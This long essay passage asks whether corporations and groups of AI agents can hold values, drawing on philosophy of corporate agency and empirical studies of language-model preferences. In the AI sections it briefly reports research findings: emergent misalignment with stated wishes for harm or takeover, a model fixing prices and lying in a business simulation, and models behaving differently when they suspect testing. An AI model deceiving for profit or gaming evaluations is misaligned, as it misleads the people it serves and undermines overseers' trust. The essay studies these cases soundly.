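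What a company did before and after it gave way can help show whether it held the value or only pretended to. If it had earlier made little-noticed sacrifices for the value, it probably held it. If it argued against the pressure, gave up as little as possible and recorded its reasons at the time, it was probably yielding to the pressure rather than using it as an excuse. Its behaviour once the pressure lifts is also evidence. If the federal government lost interest in corporate diversity programmes and Salesforce restored its goals without anyone demanding it, the cynical explanation that the company was just following the crowd would look much weaker. If Salesforce waited until its customers and employees complained, that explanation would remain plausible.

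## Whether a value has to be felt

Suppose Salesforce did restore its diversity goals, at a loss and without anyone asking it to. A sceptic could accept that this was no pretence and still deny that the company cares about equality, because it cannot care about anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. To value something is to care about it.
2. Caring about something involves having feelings about it.
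3. Groups have no feelings.
4. Therefore, groups value nothing.

The conclusion follows only if "care" means the same thing throughout the argument, and the word has two senses. An engineer may care about precision in the sense that she always gives it weight, though it never makes her happy or sad. She cares about her son in a warmer sense, and suffers when he is ill. Only the warmer kind of caring seems to involve feeling, and it is doubtful that every value is a form of it. A company can probably value accuracy or thrift without feeling anything. The argument is stronger for values that concern other people, such as compassion and respect, because warmth seems to be a large part of what we want from these values.

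### Why people expect goodwill

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the name "reactive attitudes" to resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but the contempt makes you resent him. Strawson thought that holding people responsible largely means being prepared to respond to them in these ways.

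Good conduct alone does not satisfy these attitudes. Rozeboom describes a normally withdrawn neighbour who drops by for a chat, then hints that he needs help moving some heavy cabinets next week. The chat itself was fine, but he deserves little gratitude for it. If goodwill is a feeling, a company that treated people well for a century would deserve no more gratitude than this neighbour.

Rozeboom accepts that people want goodwill, and asks what it adds to good conduct. He compares two people, Charity and Carey, who both help someone because that person's need is important. Charity enjoys helping the way other people enjoy baking bread or playing football, but does not particularly care about the people she helps. Carey takes no special pleasure in helping but cares about the people she meets, and she seems to deserve much more credit. Charity's motive would also mislead her if someone preferred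 to manage alone, because she would still want to help.

Rozeboom concludes that Carey has direct concern and Charity lacks it. When Carey deliberates, she counts the person in front of her in his own right, whatever else she wants or enjoys. Warm feelings usually accompany direct concern in humans, so we treat them as a sign of it. But Rozeboom argues that the concern itself consists in which reasons an agent considers and how much weight it gives them.

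### How a procedure could show concern

On Rozeboom's account, caring for someone affects an agent's reasoning in three ways. The agent understands what the person's situation is like, keeps track of anything that threatens the person's well-being, and wants to remove those threats for the person's own sake. He imagines a dairy company developing a new cheese. The company investigates whether people can eat the usual amount as part of a healthy diet, whether the packaging encourages them to eat too much, and whether waste from its suppliers' farms harms them. It has a rule against any plan that would significantly harm the people it monitors, unless the plan is necessary to prevent comparable harm to others.

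Respect works in a similar way. A company might have a rule that its policies must leave contractors free to run their personal lives, including what they post on social media, unless a very important aim requires otherwise. The chief executive may support the rule because he expects it to make contractors more innovative, and the finance director because it will reduce staff turnover. Managers may follow it only to earn their bonuses. Rozeboom argues that the company then respects its contractors even if nobody in it respects them.

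Good procedures alone do not earn a company credit for a particular action. The dairy company deserves credit for a healthier cheese only if its concern for consumers helped guide the decision. If the marketing department chose the recipe because it would sell, the company is like a shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep his customers.

Rozeboom says that sympathy's role in deliberation is to supply information about how someone is faring, which surveys and reports can also supply. One weakness of this account is that it leaves out how sympathy often guides what people look for. A parent who sees a child struggling with a packet may notice a problem that no survey covered. The company can hire people who notice such things, but then its concern depends partly on feelings, though not its own.

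Another worry is that people who follow a rule for money will readily exchange it for a different one. Rozeboom replies that a company's procedures are its motives, and that an agent's motives are no worse now just because they might easily change. That may be enough to give a company credit for one action, but a value has to be stable. If the finance director would scrap the contractors' rule once it no longer reduced turnover, and nobody could stop him, the company's respect would last only as long as it was profitable.

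A critic may say that even a company with a stable procedure is only performing concern more convincingly. Rozeboom acknowledges the worry that a company merely mimics respect, but he treats it as part of a general dispute about functionalism and doesn't pursue it. One can add in his defence that a performed value does not guide decisions, whereas the dairy company's rule stops it from selling certain products, even when this costs it money and nobody outside would know. The critic can still fairly say that nothing matters to the dairy company in the way that the engineer's son's health matters to her.

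### Whether guilt has to hurt

Guilt is a harder test than concern because it seems to be unpleasant by nature. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a company can be in a state that serves the same functions as guilt. They say that guilt keeps a person's attention on the wrong she has done and gives her a reason, independent of fear of punishment, to put things right.

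They continue the story of ACME's polluted river. A competitor, B-Corp, publishes detailed evidence that ACME's new production line is responsible, and the public is outraged. After a quick investigation, ACME's board votes unanimously that the company is to blame. ACME reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage. Employees start to take more care with chemicals, their colleagues encourage it, and the habit spreads. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false.

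ACME's response might still be a calculated attempt to save its reputation. Björnsson and Hess answer that its policy may simply be to compensate people it has harmed, even at some cost. ACME may have adopted the policy partly out of concern for its image, but recognizing that it is at fault is now enough for it to act. They compare this with human guilt, which may have evolved because it was useful but does not involve a calculation each time. The example would be more convincing without the public outcry. If ACME discovered the pollution itself and reported it when nobody else suspected anything, fear for its reputation would explain much less.

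Some philosophers think that this leaves out feeling, which they consider the most important thing. Amy Sepinwall argues that we blame people partly to make them feel the discomfort of guilt. Björnsson and Hess deny that a responsible agent must be able to suffer, but they also suggest that companies have a substitute for pain, because a company that tries to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and commitments and has reason to avoid that conflict. This is the least persuasive part of their case. A merger can also cause conflict within a company, and a difficult reorganisation would hardly satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer to feel remorse.

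Björnsson and Hess have a stronger argument against people who already accept that companies have beliefs and aims. If a state counts as a company's belief because of its function, these people need a reason why a state could not count as guilt in the same way. The obvious reason is that guilt, unlike belief, has to feel like something. Björnsson and Hess reply that the feeling matters to moral agency only because of what it makes people notice and do. They admit that some readers will instead conclude that companies do not have beliefs either.

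### Feelings that come from the members

In *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, Rich (2016) rejects the premise that groups have no feelings. She criticises Peter French's later view that a company's rules can turn an employee's apology into the company's regret even if nobody regrets anything. French compares this with an American president apologising to Hawaiians for past military actions. Rich replies that people would consider the apology counterfeit if they knew the president felt no remorse on the country's behalf.

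She proposes instead that a company acquires emotions from its members through its decision structure, much as it acquires knowledge. In one of her examples, a student is murdered in the small town where all of a company's directors live. In their grief, they vote to create a scholarship for local students, and their sadness becomes the company's. But if a chief executive punches a manager who is sleeping with her husband, the anger is hers alone, because it has nothing to do with the company's business.

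This gives the critic real feelings, but they may belong to people in the company rather than to the company itself. Rich accepts that companies do not originate emotions, and compares them to a football team, which scores a goal with a player's foot. But although the rules of football can make a player's kick count as the team's goal, they cannot make the team feel the pain of his broken leg. The directors' grief explains the scholarship, and there is no sign that the company feels any grief of its own.

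Rich also attributes emotions to companies too easily. She describes an employee at an advertising agency who is disgusted by a sleazy beer advertisement. If the employee says nothing, the disgust remains private. If she raises it at a meeting and her colleagues discuss it but make the advertisement anyway, Rich says the disgust becomes part of the company's moral sense. That may be right if the discussion makes the agency hesitate over the next advertisement, but not if the agency heard her objection and changed nothing.

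Rich does show how feelings can enter a company's decisions and draw attention to things its procedures would miss. She does not think that more feeling always improves decisions. People generally prefer to have a court decide a punishment rather than the victim's family, because anger can lead to excess. A company that feels little may be less compassionate than its members, but it may also be fairer.

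### Answering to other people

In April 2017, United Airlines had David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, forcibly removed from a plane, and he was seriously injured. The airline first tried to blame him, which made people angrier. In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm start from reactions like this one. They ask whether a company can take part in the exchange that blame begins, rather than what inner states it has.

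They set three conditions, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall. First, other people must be able to form reactive attitudes towards the company. Second, they must be able to start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes, which requires a channel to the people who make decisions. If a company hires someone to read complaints on social media but the complaints never reach those decision-makers, people are talking about the company, not to it. Third, the company must recognise that other people have the authority to make claims on it. It has to give their complaints weight because of who is complaining, and then justify itself or admit fault, make amends and change.

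David Shoemaker objects that angry people want remorse, which he regards as a painful appreciation of what one did from the victim's point of view. Without the pain, he argues, they can never be sure that an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody can be certain of another person's sincerity either, so a credible sign has to be enough. Compensation and a binding change of policy could provide one. This reply addresses the point about certainty, but not the desire for remorse itself. A widow may want the company to grasp what it took from her, and even a credible new policy may not satisfy her.

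They also argue that some autistic people lack the usual emotional responses but recognise other people's claims and are plainly moral agents. Psychopaths, in their view, are not moral agents because they do not recognise anyone's moral authority. The comparison shows that responsibility does not depend on one standard set of emotions, but not that an agent with no feelings could be responsible, since autistic people have feelings.

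Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any actual company meets their conditions, so the critic could accept their theory and add that no company does. But the theory changes what it means to call a company's apology a performance. Under it, if United listened to a passenger only because his video was bad for business, its apology was a performance, whether or not anyone at the airline felt sorry.

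### Could a group be conscious?

Most people in this debate take it for granted that companies have no experiences of their own. Eric Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) argues against this assumption. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Materialists usually think brains are conscious because of how they are organised. Brains process a great deal of information, monitor themselves and respond flexibly to the world. The United States does all of this too. Its citizens exchange vast amounts of information, and it counts its population, guards its borders and responds to attacks.

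Schwitzgebel uses imaginary aliens to test objections to the idea that a country could be conscious, such as that it is too scattered or that its parts are already conscious. In one species, the brain is spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light. In another, the head contains millions of ants instead of nerve cells. If these creatures behaved as intelligently as people do, a materialist could hardly use what they were made of as a reason to deny that they were conscious. But the aliens seem conscious largely because they speak and act like individual people, and the United States doesn't. The argument shows that materialists need a principled reason to exclude countries, but leaves open whether they can find one.

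One reason comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It measures how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate. Under its exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious. Suppose each employee's brain scored 100 and ACME as a whole scored 5. The employees would be conscious and ACME would not. But if better communications raised ACME's score to 101, the company would become conscious and its employees would stop being conscious, even if they went on talking as before. That is hard to believe, and Schwitzgebel rejects such rules.

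List used the theory more cautiously in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), arguing tentatively that group agents lack felt experience because organisations integrate information far less than brains do. This seems the most reasonable view at present, though the theory is controversial and nobody can calculate its score for a human brain, let alone a company. Even a conscious company might not feel what the critic wants it to feel, because its experiences might have nothing to do with the people it claims to care about.

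### What people say about companies' feelings

In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it natural to say that the company believed, wanted or intended something, but much less natural to say that it felt joy or pain. The wording mattered even for a single emotion. People found it natural to say that a company was upset about a court's ruling, but odd to say that it was feeling upset.

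Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery pointed out that only one of these two sentences mentions what the company is upset about, so they differ in more than the word "feeling". Adam Arico found that this sort of context affects how natural sentences like these sound. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute feelings to groups. Björnsson and Hess cite this work, but they also cite a suggestion by Mark Phelan and colleagues that people who attribute feelings to a company may really be thinking of its employees.

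The later studies make the original contrast less sharp, and none of them can show whether companies feel anything. They are evidence against the claim that people who talk about a company's aims are really talking about its feelings, since many people accept talk of aims but resist talk of feelings. But wanting is not the same as caring, so the experiments do not establish that people think a company can be compassionate.

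### Values, blame and welfare

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. A group may have values without being a proper target of blame or credit, and it may be a proper target without having any welfare of its own.

Morrison and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with ImpactCo, an imaginary charity that runs excellent schools in poor countries and will do anything to keep them open. When it learns that an employee has sexually abused pupils, it covers up the abuse to protect its funding. ImpactCo clearly values education, since it gives the schools enormous weight. But its culture allows it to consider the victims only as a threat to its mission, so Morrison and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent. The charity then escapes moral responsibility because it is so indifferent, which is an uncomfortable result. They soften it by arguing that authorities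 may still be justified in punishing such an organisation, and its managers can be responsible in any case.

Blame and credit also come in several kinds. Baddorf and McKay think that people can reasonably admire or disdain a group for its character, but that groups cannot deserve at least one kind of moral blame. Credit affects whom people trust. Rozeboom imagines a paper manufacturer, Papyrus, that pays to clean a river it helped to pollute. If it acted only to improve its reputation, the campaigners who asked for its help can be grateful but should stay wary. If its procedures gave direct weight to the people living by the river, they have reason to trust it with the next project, even if Papyrus feels nothing.

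Feeling is hardest to do without when the question is whether a company's own welfare matters. A dog's welfare matters because it can suffer, although nobody holds it morally responsible. A company could be morally responsible without having welfare that matters. Rozeboom suggests that full moral standing depends partly on being vulnerable to other people through feelings such as attachment and betrayal, which companies lack. Rich also denies that the ability to reason morally gives human beings most of their value. Björnsson and Hess say their argument does not commit them to giving companies' interests moral weight, and point out that the same question arises for increasingly sophisticated artificial intelligence.

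If ACME goes bankrupt, its employees may lose their livelihoods and its customers a supplier, and those losses matter. Unless groups can have experiences, as Schwitzgebel suggests, the bankruptcy does not also harm ACME itself. A group of AI agents could differ from ACME here only if the group had experiences or its individual members did. Whether individual AI agents have experiences is a separate dispute.

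## Whether a single language model holds values or plays a part

Even people who doubt that ACME has values accept that its employees can have them. Most members of today's multi-agent systems are language models, and it is much less clear whether each model has values, or whether those values stay the same from task to task. On a summative account, a group of models without values has no values either, and a group of models whose values change with the task has values that depend on what it is doing.

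### How training produces a character

In pre-training, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict how pieces of text continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce a story like this, a model has to keep track of what both characters want and what Linda does not know. Practice on a vast amount of text teaches it to write in the voices of many different people, honest and dishonest.

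Post-training makes one character the default. Developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic also uses a written constitution. According to Fortune (2026), its model Claude applies the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) notes that little had been published on this kind of training by mid-2026, so outsiders know more about its aims than about how well it works.

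Developers use a constitution to change the model it describes. Otherwise, it could be as idle as ACME's environmental policy. Marks and colleagues argue that training affects more than the replies developers reward. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A model trained on requests that explicitly asked for insecure code did not express such desires. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches her to be a bully, and praising her for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches her to act.

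This is good evidence that training can produce something as broad as a character trait, since learning separate rules about code would not have affected the model's other conversations. But it also suggests that the assistant's good character may be fragile, if training on one narrow task can change so much of it.

### Whether the character is only a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the assistant as a part that the model plays. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without thinking that the actor made the same mistake. Similarly, if someone instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, we can say that its character intends to deceive the buyer, without attributing that intention to the model. An actor has his own beliefs and aims offstage, but Shanahan and colleagues think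 the model has none, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". If so, an honest assistant would also be a part the model plays, just like the dishonest car dealer.

Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing a part and holding values begins to look moot once a chatbot can affect the world, for example by sending emails. A deceived buyer loses the same amount of money either way. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, reply that the difference still affects what happens next, because a model that only plays a deceiver may stop deceiving when it switches to another character. They also report that Shanahan has since suggested that some systems built on language models may be best understood as having beliefs and intentions.

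Interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and aims to anything whose behavior this helps them predict, have a stronger reply. According to Berger and Dung, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a model that never drops a character has that character's mental states, at least in the interpretationist sense. If a model behaved as an honest assistant would in every situation, even when a lie would have helped it finish its task, then saying it was only playing an honest assistant would not change any prediction about its behavior.

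*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) helps to explain why this reply doesn't imply that every fictional character is an agent. It describes a game in which a woman called Roberta plays a queen. We could predict what happens in the game by attributing beliefs to the queen, but Roberta's beliefs and her desire to keep up the pretence would let us predict it equally well, so we don't need to attribute a separate mind to the queen. With a language model, there may be no counterpart to Roberta. If nothing behind the assistant has separate aims, only the assistant's aims can help us predict what it does.

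Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has purposes of its own behind the assistant it plays. On one view, the model is like an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask for its own purposes. The assistant's apparent values would then be performed, and the creature might drop them when they became inconvenient. On another view, the model is more like a simulation engine that works out what the assistant would do and has no purposes. Interpretationists could then easily attribute values to the assistant.

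Some philosophers think that having values requires suitable internal states as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can represent the world, citing a study that found information about the locations of places and the dates of events inside models trained only on text. They also acknowledge less favourable evidence, such as a finding that a model trained on the board game Othello relies partly on thousands of simple rules. But a model could represent where a city is without caring about it, so the research on personality traits that Marks and colleagues describe is more relevant. It found internal patterns that are active when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people, and artificially strengthening these patterns makes the assistant behave in the same way. However, Berger and Dung point out that it is hard to tell whether such a pattern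 belongs to the model itself or to its representation of a character.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the systems we talk to quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. We can attribute these states from behaviour without first deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. He ties each quasi-agent to a conversation and its memory, rather than to the model or the computer that runs it. If he is right, five agents that use one model in separate conversations are five members of a group, although the same training gave them all their character.

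### How coherent a model's preferences are

The interpretationist reply depends on how consistently models keep to their part. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a sum of money. They then tried to describe all of a model's choices with one utility function. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses A over B is

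Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the two averages are equal, the model chooses A half the time. If A's average is higher by exactly the value of the square root, it chooses A about 84 per cent of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. They were also more decisive and less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The pattern held under rewording and translation into seven languages. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

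Other researchers have found models less consistent. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking a moral question in several ways reveals contradictions that a single phrasing hides. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that the preferences inferred from a model depend on the form of the question, but adds that people are inconsistent too. How much they say they would pay for something also depends on how they are asked. Some inconsistency therefore does not show that models lack values, unless it also shows that people lack them.

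Changing the task is a harder test than changing the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task specified. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes 20 times in each of the five contexts, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

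The overall rankings hardly changed. The average correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But many individual outcomes moved up or down, and so did the exchange rates between them, meaning how many units of one outcome are worth one unit of another.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Average change in rank | Median change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
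| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 2.7 places | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 1.5 places | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 3.0 places | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 places | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 places | 3.68 times |

The last column divides the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. These ratios can exaggerate the change because they become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero. When Trhlik and colleagues used a fixed sum of money as the standard, the value of a human life still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

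Trhlik and colleagues consider Claude the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model the least, but the table only partly supports this. The small model's outcomes shifted about as much as Claude's, though fewer of the shifts were statistically significant, possibly because its answers were noisier. Claude's exchange rates did change much more. Claude's sensitivity to context need not contradict the finding that larger models are more coherent, since a model can be very consistent within each task and still apply different standards in different tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this view.

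The most worrying change concerned Claude itself. When it was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did the same for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

In a separate experiment on how models rank countries, changing the task affected their choices far more than rewording the prompt. One Llama model's choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between tasks, but in only 3 of 30 comparisons between paraphrases. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user expects. A human ghostwriter might also put different opinions into a school essay and a Reddit post without changing her mind.

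Two models that give the same answers may also differ in how stable those answers are. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that ended training with similar preferences but had acquired different ones in the first stage of post-training. That first stage largely determined how well their preferences withstood contrary suggestions in a prompt.

### What models say and what they do

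All of these preferences are answers to hypothetical questions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that appear in people's real conversations with a language model and arranged them in a hierarchy. Real conversations are better evidence of what a model usually expresses than forced choices between a life and a million dollars. But a model can express concern for honesty in thousands of conversations where telling the truth has no drawback, just as ACME can advertise its honesty on every page of its website.

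Other studies compare a model's stated values with the choices it then makes. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) made this comparison across a range of cultural and social scenarios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly scored below 0.25, and the best result was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Later work still finds this gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios in five domains, asking them to state their values, reason about the situation and write what they would say in it. Their dialogue often failed to match their stated values, even when they had reasoned about those values first. Having other AI agents check and rewrite the finished dialogue worked better than trying to improve the reasoning. For the model that wrote the first draft, this is closer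 to having a value enforced than to acquiring one, though the checking might count as part of a commitment held by the whole system.

A dialogue in a made-up scenario is still only a weak kind of action. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. This was a divergence case, because honesty and profit required different actions, and the model chose profit. As with Birch, one such choice doesn't prove that honesty had no weight. The model might have refused to tell a more harmful lie, or told the truth if its instructions had been less one-sided.

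The model may also have been only playing along. Berger and Dung describe researchers who noticed that models sometimes add stage directions when they deceive someone in an invented scenario, which suggests that the models are writing fiction. Models can also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, just as the clean river was weaker evidence about ACME while the inspector kept visiting.

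### What one can attribute to a model

Unlike a passing preference, a value has to be stable and to affect decisions even when that means giving something up. Language models meet the first condition to different degrees for different values. The five models in Trhlik and colleagues' study ranked broad kinds of outcome in much the same way whatever they were writing, so it is reasonable to attribute to them a stable tendency to choose saving a life over receiving money. But the sum at which a model values a life can nearly double with the task, so no particular figure should be attributed to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have no single way of weighing preventing AI self-modification against preventing a death.

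The evidence on the second condition is weaker, because most of these studies asked models to choose between hypothetical outcomes or write made-up conversations. Testing a model on the group's own task, with something at stake, is therefore a better way to predict how it will behave in the group than relying on its answers to a questionnaire.

Calling such a disposition a value does not imply that the model feels anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish interpretationism from the view that beliefs and desires require consciousness. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences. The experiments on preferences cannot show whether a model feels anything, because it could make the same choices either way.

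## How groups of AI agents acquire values, and what their rules contribute

Testing a model on a group's own task requires putting it among other agents, where it may behave differently than it does alone. One has to know what such a group consists of before one can say whether it has values. This is harder to determine than it is for ACME, because a single model can fill every role.

### Members, copies and replacements

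Suppose ACME hands its purchasing to twelve AI agents. They might all be copies of one model, which start with the same dispositions and differ only in their instructions and what each has seen since. They might run on models from several developers and start with different dispositions. Or a coordinating agent might divide up the work, give the others roles such as buyer and inspector, and combine their results. A coordinator makes the group look more like a company, but it may also leave one member in charge of everything, like a founder who makes all her firm's decisions.

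Agreement within a group is stronger evidence when its members reach their judgments independently. If twelve human buyers with separate careers all distrust a supplier, ACME has good reason to listen. Twelve copies of one model may all distrust the supplier because of the same mistake, which a majority vote among them will not correct.

The running agent, which combines a model with instructions and a memory, is a better candidate for a member of a group than the model alone. If the model were the member, twelve copies of it would make a group of one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes such agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their human owners write text files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that carry its memory from one session to the next.

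A running agent belongs to ACME's purchasing group if the group's procedures give its output a role in the group's decisions. The inspector is a member if the coordinator has to consider its objections. A supplier's agent that negotiates with the group is not a member, and neither is a program that only adds up prices. An agent that runs for five minutes to check one contract is a member for those five minutes. If a human manager has to approve large orders, she is also a member, and the group is mixed.

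Now suppose ACME replaces the model in all twelve agents overnight. The group keeps its instructions, records and approval rules, as a company does when its staff change. A company can also pass on unwritten habits, because staff usually leave a few at a time and newcomers learn from those who remain. ACME's new agents have no old agents to learn from, so the old agents' unwritten habits are lost unless the new model happens to share them.

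### A preference that appears only in the group

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. The main experiment used 24 copies of one model. In each round, a program drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds and was instructed to maximise its own points, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger population.

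The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and with each model, all the agents ended up using the same letter. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Each agent was only trying to match its current partner, and nobody had given them the aim of agreeing as a group.

Some letters won more often than others. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A. The summative account easily explains this result, because each agent already preferred A at the start. It less easily explains the result when only Q and M were offered. The populations favoured M, even though agents with no memory chose the two letters about equally often. The figures for Llama 3.1 show how this can happen.

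| What the agent has experienced | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50.8% |
| It chose Q and failed, then chose M and failed | 54.9% |
| It chose M and failed, then chose Q and failed | 84.8% |

After one round, the agents nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched from one that had not. Once an agent had failed with both letters, that pattern no longer determined its choice. If the agents treated Q and M alike, the last two percentages in the table would add up to 100, because the two histories are mirror images. They add up to almost 140, so the agents favoured M. By the third round, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time, which made M more likely to succeed and therefore to be repeated.

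Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true of the agents' first choices, which were statistically indistinguishable from a 50/50 split over 10,000 trials. But an individualist can point out that every copy of the model reacts lopsidedly to a particular pair of failures. Someone who knew about that reaction and the rules of the game could predict the result without mentioning the group. The same was true of Pettit's workshop. In practice, though, a developer testing agents one at a time would probably ask each for its preference and find none.

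The experiment also gives some evidence about whether a group's practices survive when its model is replaced. The researchers started new populations with memories that contained only one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The share of newcomers needed to make everyone else switch ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 agents whose memories contained only Q switched to M without any newcomers. So whether a record sustains a practice can depend on the model. If ACME copied its purchasing records into a new model, the group might drop a practice that every record supported.

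These were small games in which models that are now old chose between meaningless letters, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a practice that matters to the agents' task.

### What discussion does to moral judgements

Moral judgements are closer to values than letters are. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. In a typical dilemma, someone can save five people by pushing one person to his death. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree, and then each agent reflected privately and gave a final rating.

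The groups were more willing to accept the harm. For dilemmas in which someone inflicts the harm directly, the researchers' statistical model estimates that the odds of an agent rating the act above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group (an increase of 0.594 in log-odds). Willingness did not change significantly when the harm was more remote, such as when someone flips a switch. All six AI models shifted toward accepting the harm, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

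Groups of people shift in a similar way. A study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that people who decide together pay more attention to consequences, without caring less about moral rules. The shift did not have the same explanation in every model. Five of the six models, all except Qwen3, scored significantly higher in pairs or groups than alone on a questionnaire that measures willingness to harm someone for a greater good. The researchers also suggest that groups of models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Their figures for individual models make this doubtful, since none became significantly more impartial and three became significantly less so.

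A developer who approves a model after testing it alone could therefore be surprised by what several copies recommend to a hospital. But the result supports the idea of a group with its own values less than the paper's title might suggest. In Pettit's workshop, the group reached a conclusion that its members still rejected. Here, discussion changed the members' own ratings, so a summative account can simply add up the new ones. It would also be useful to test a single agent that reconsiders its answer six times. If its ratings shifted just as far, the cause would be the extra reasoning rather than discussion with other agents.

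The ratings are also only judgements about imaginary cases. As with the worker-owners' resolution on safety, a group of models can approve of a sacrifice in discussion without being disposed to make one.

### Changing the mix of values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, built a simulated community of 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, with three factories. Every day each resident chose a factory to work in and received an equal share of its output. Residents could also explore, send messages, give resources away or attack one another. Each needed about one unit of resources a day, and the simulation removed any resident that ran out.

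A factory with n workers produced a fraction of its maximum output equal to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.3(n − 6)</sup>).

With six workers it ran at half its capacity, and with twelve at about 86 per cent. Together, the three factories could produce at most 25 units a day, just enough to feed 25 residents. If the residents spread evenly over the factories, output would be only about 17 units a day. Each resident would then use up, on average, about a third of a unit of savings a day, so the seven to nine units they began with would last three to four weeks.

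The researchers used written instructions to strengthen or remove one value at a time from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten. They measured the average size of the population over the whole simulation, relative to its starting size. The population quickly collapsed when they removed benevolence or security from every resident, and it stayed low when they strengthened power or stimulation. Changing conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled down.

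As more residents received the instruction, the results changed abruptly rather than in proportion. Survival dropped sharply once about a quarter of the residents, or roughly six of the 25, had lost their benevolence. For a stronger desire for power, the abrupt change came at about three quarters. The number of members who hold a value would therefore poorly predict what happens to the community, because the sixth selfish resident can matter much more than the third.

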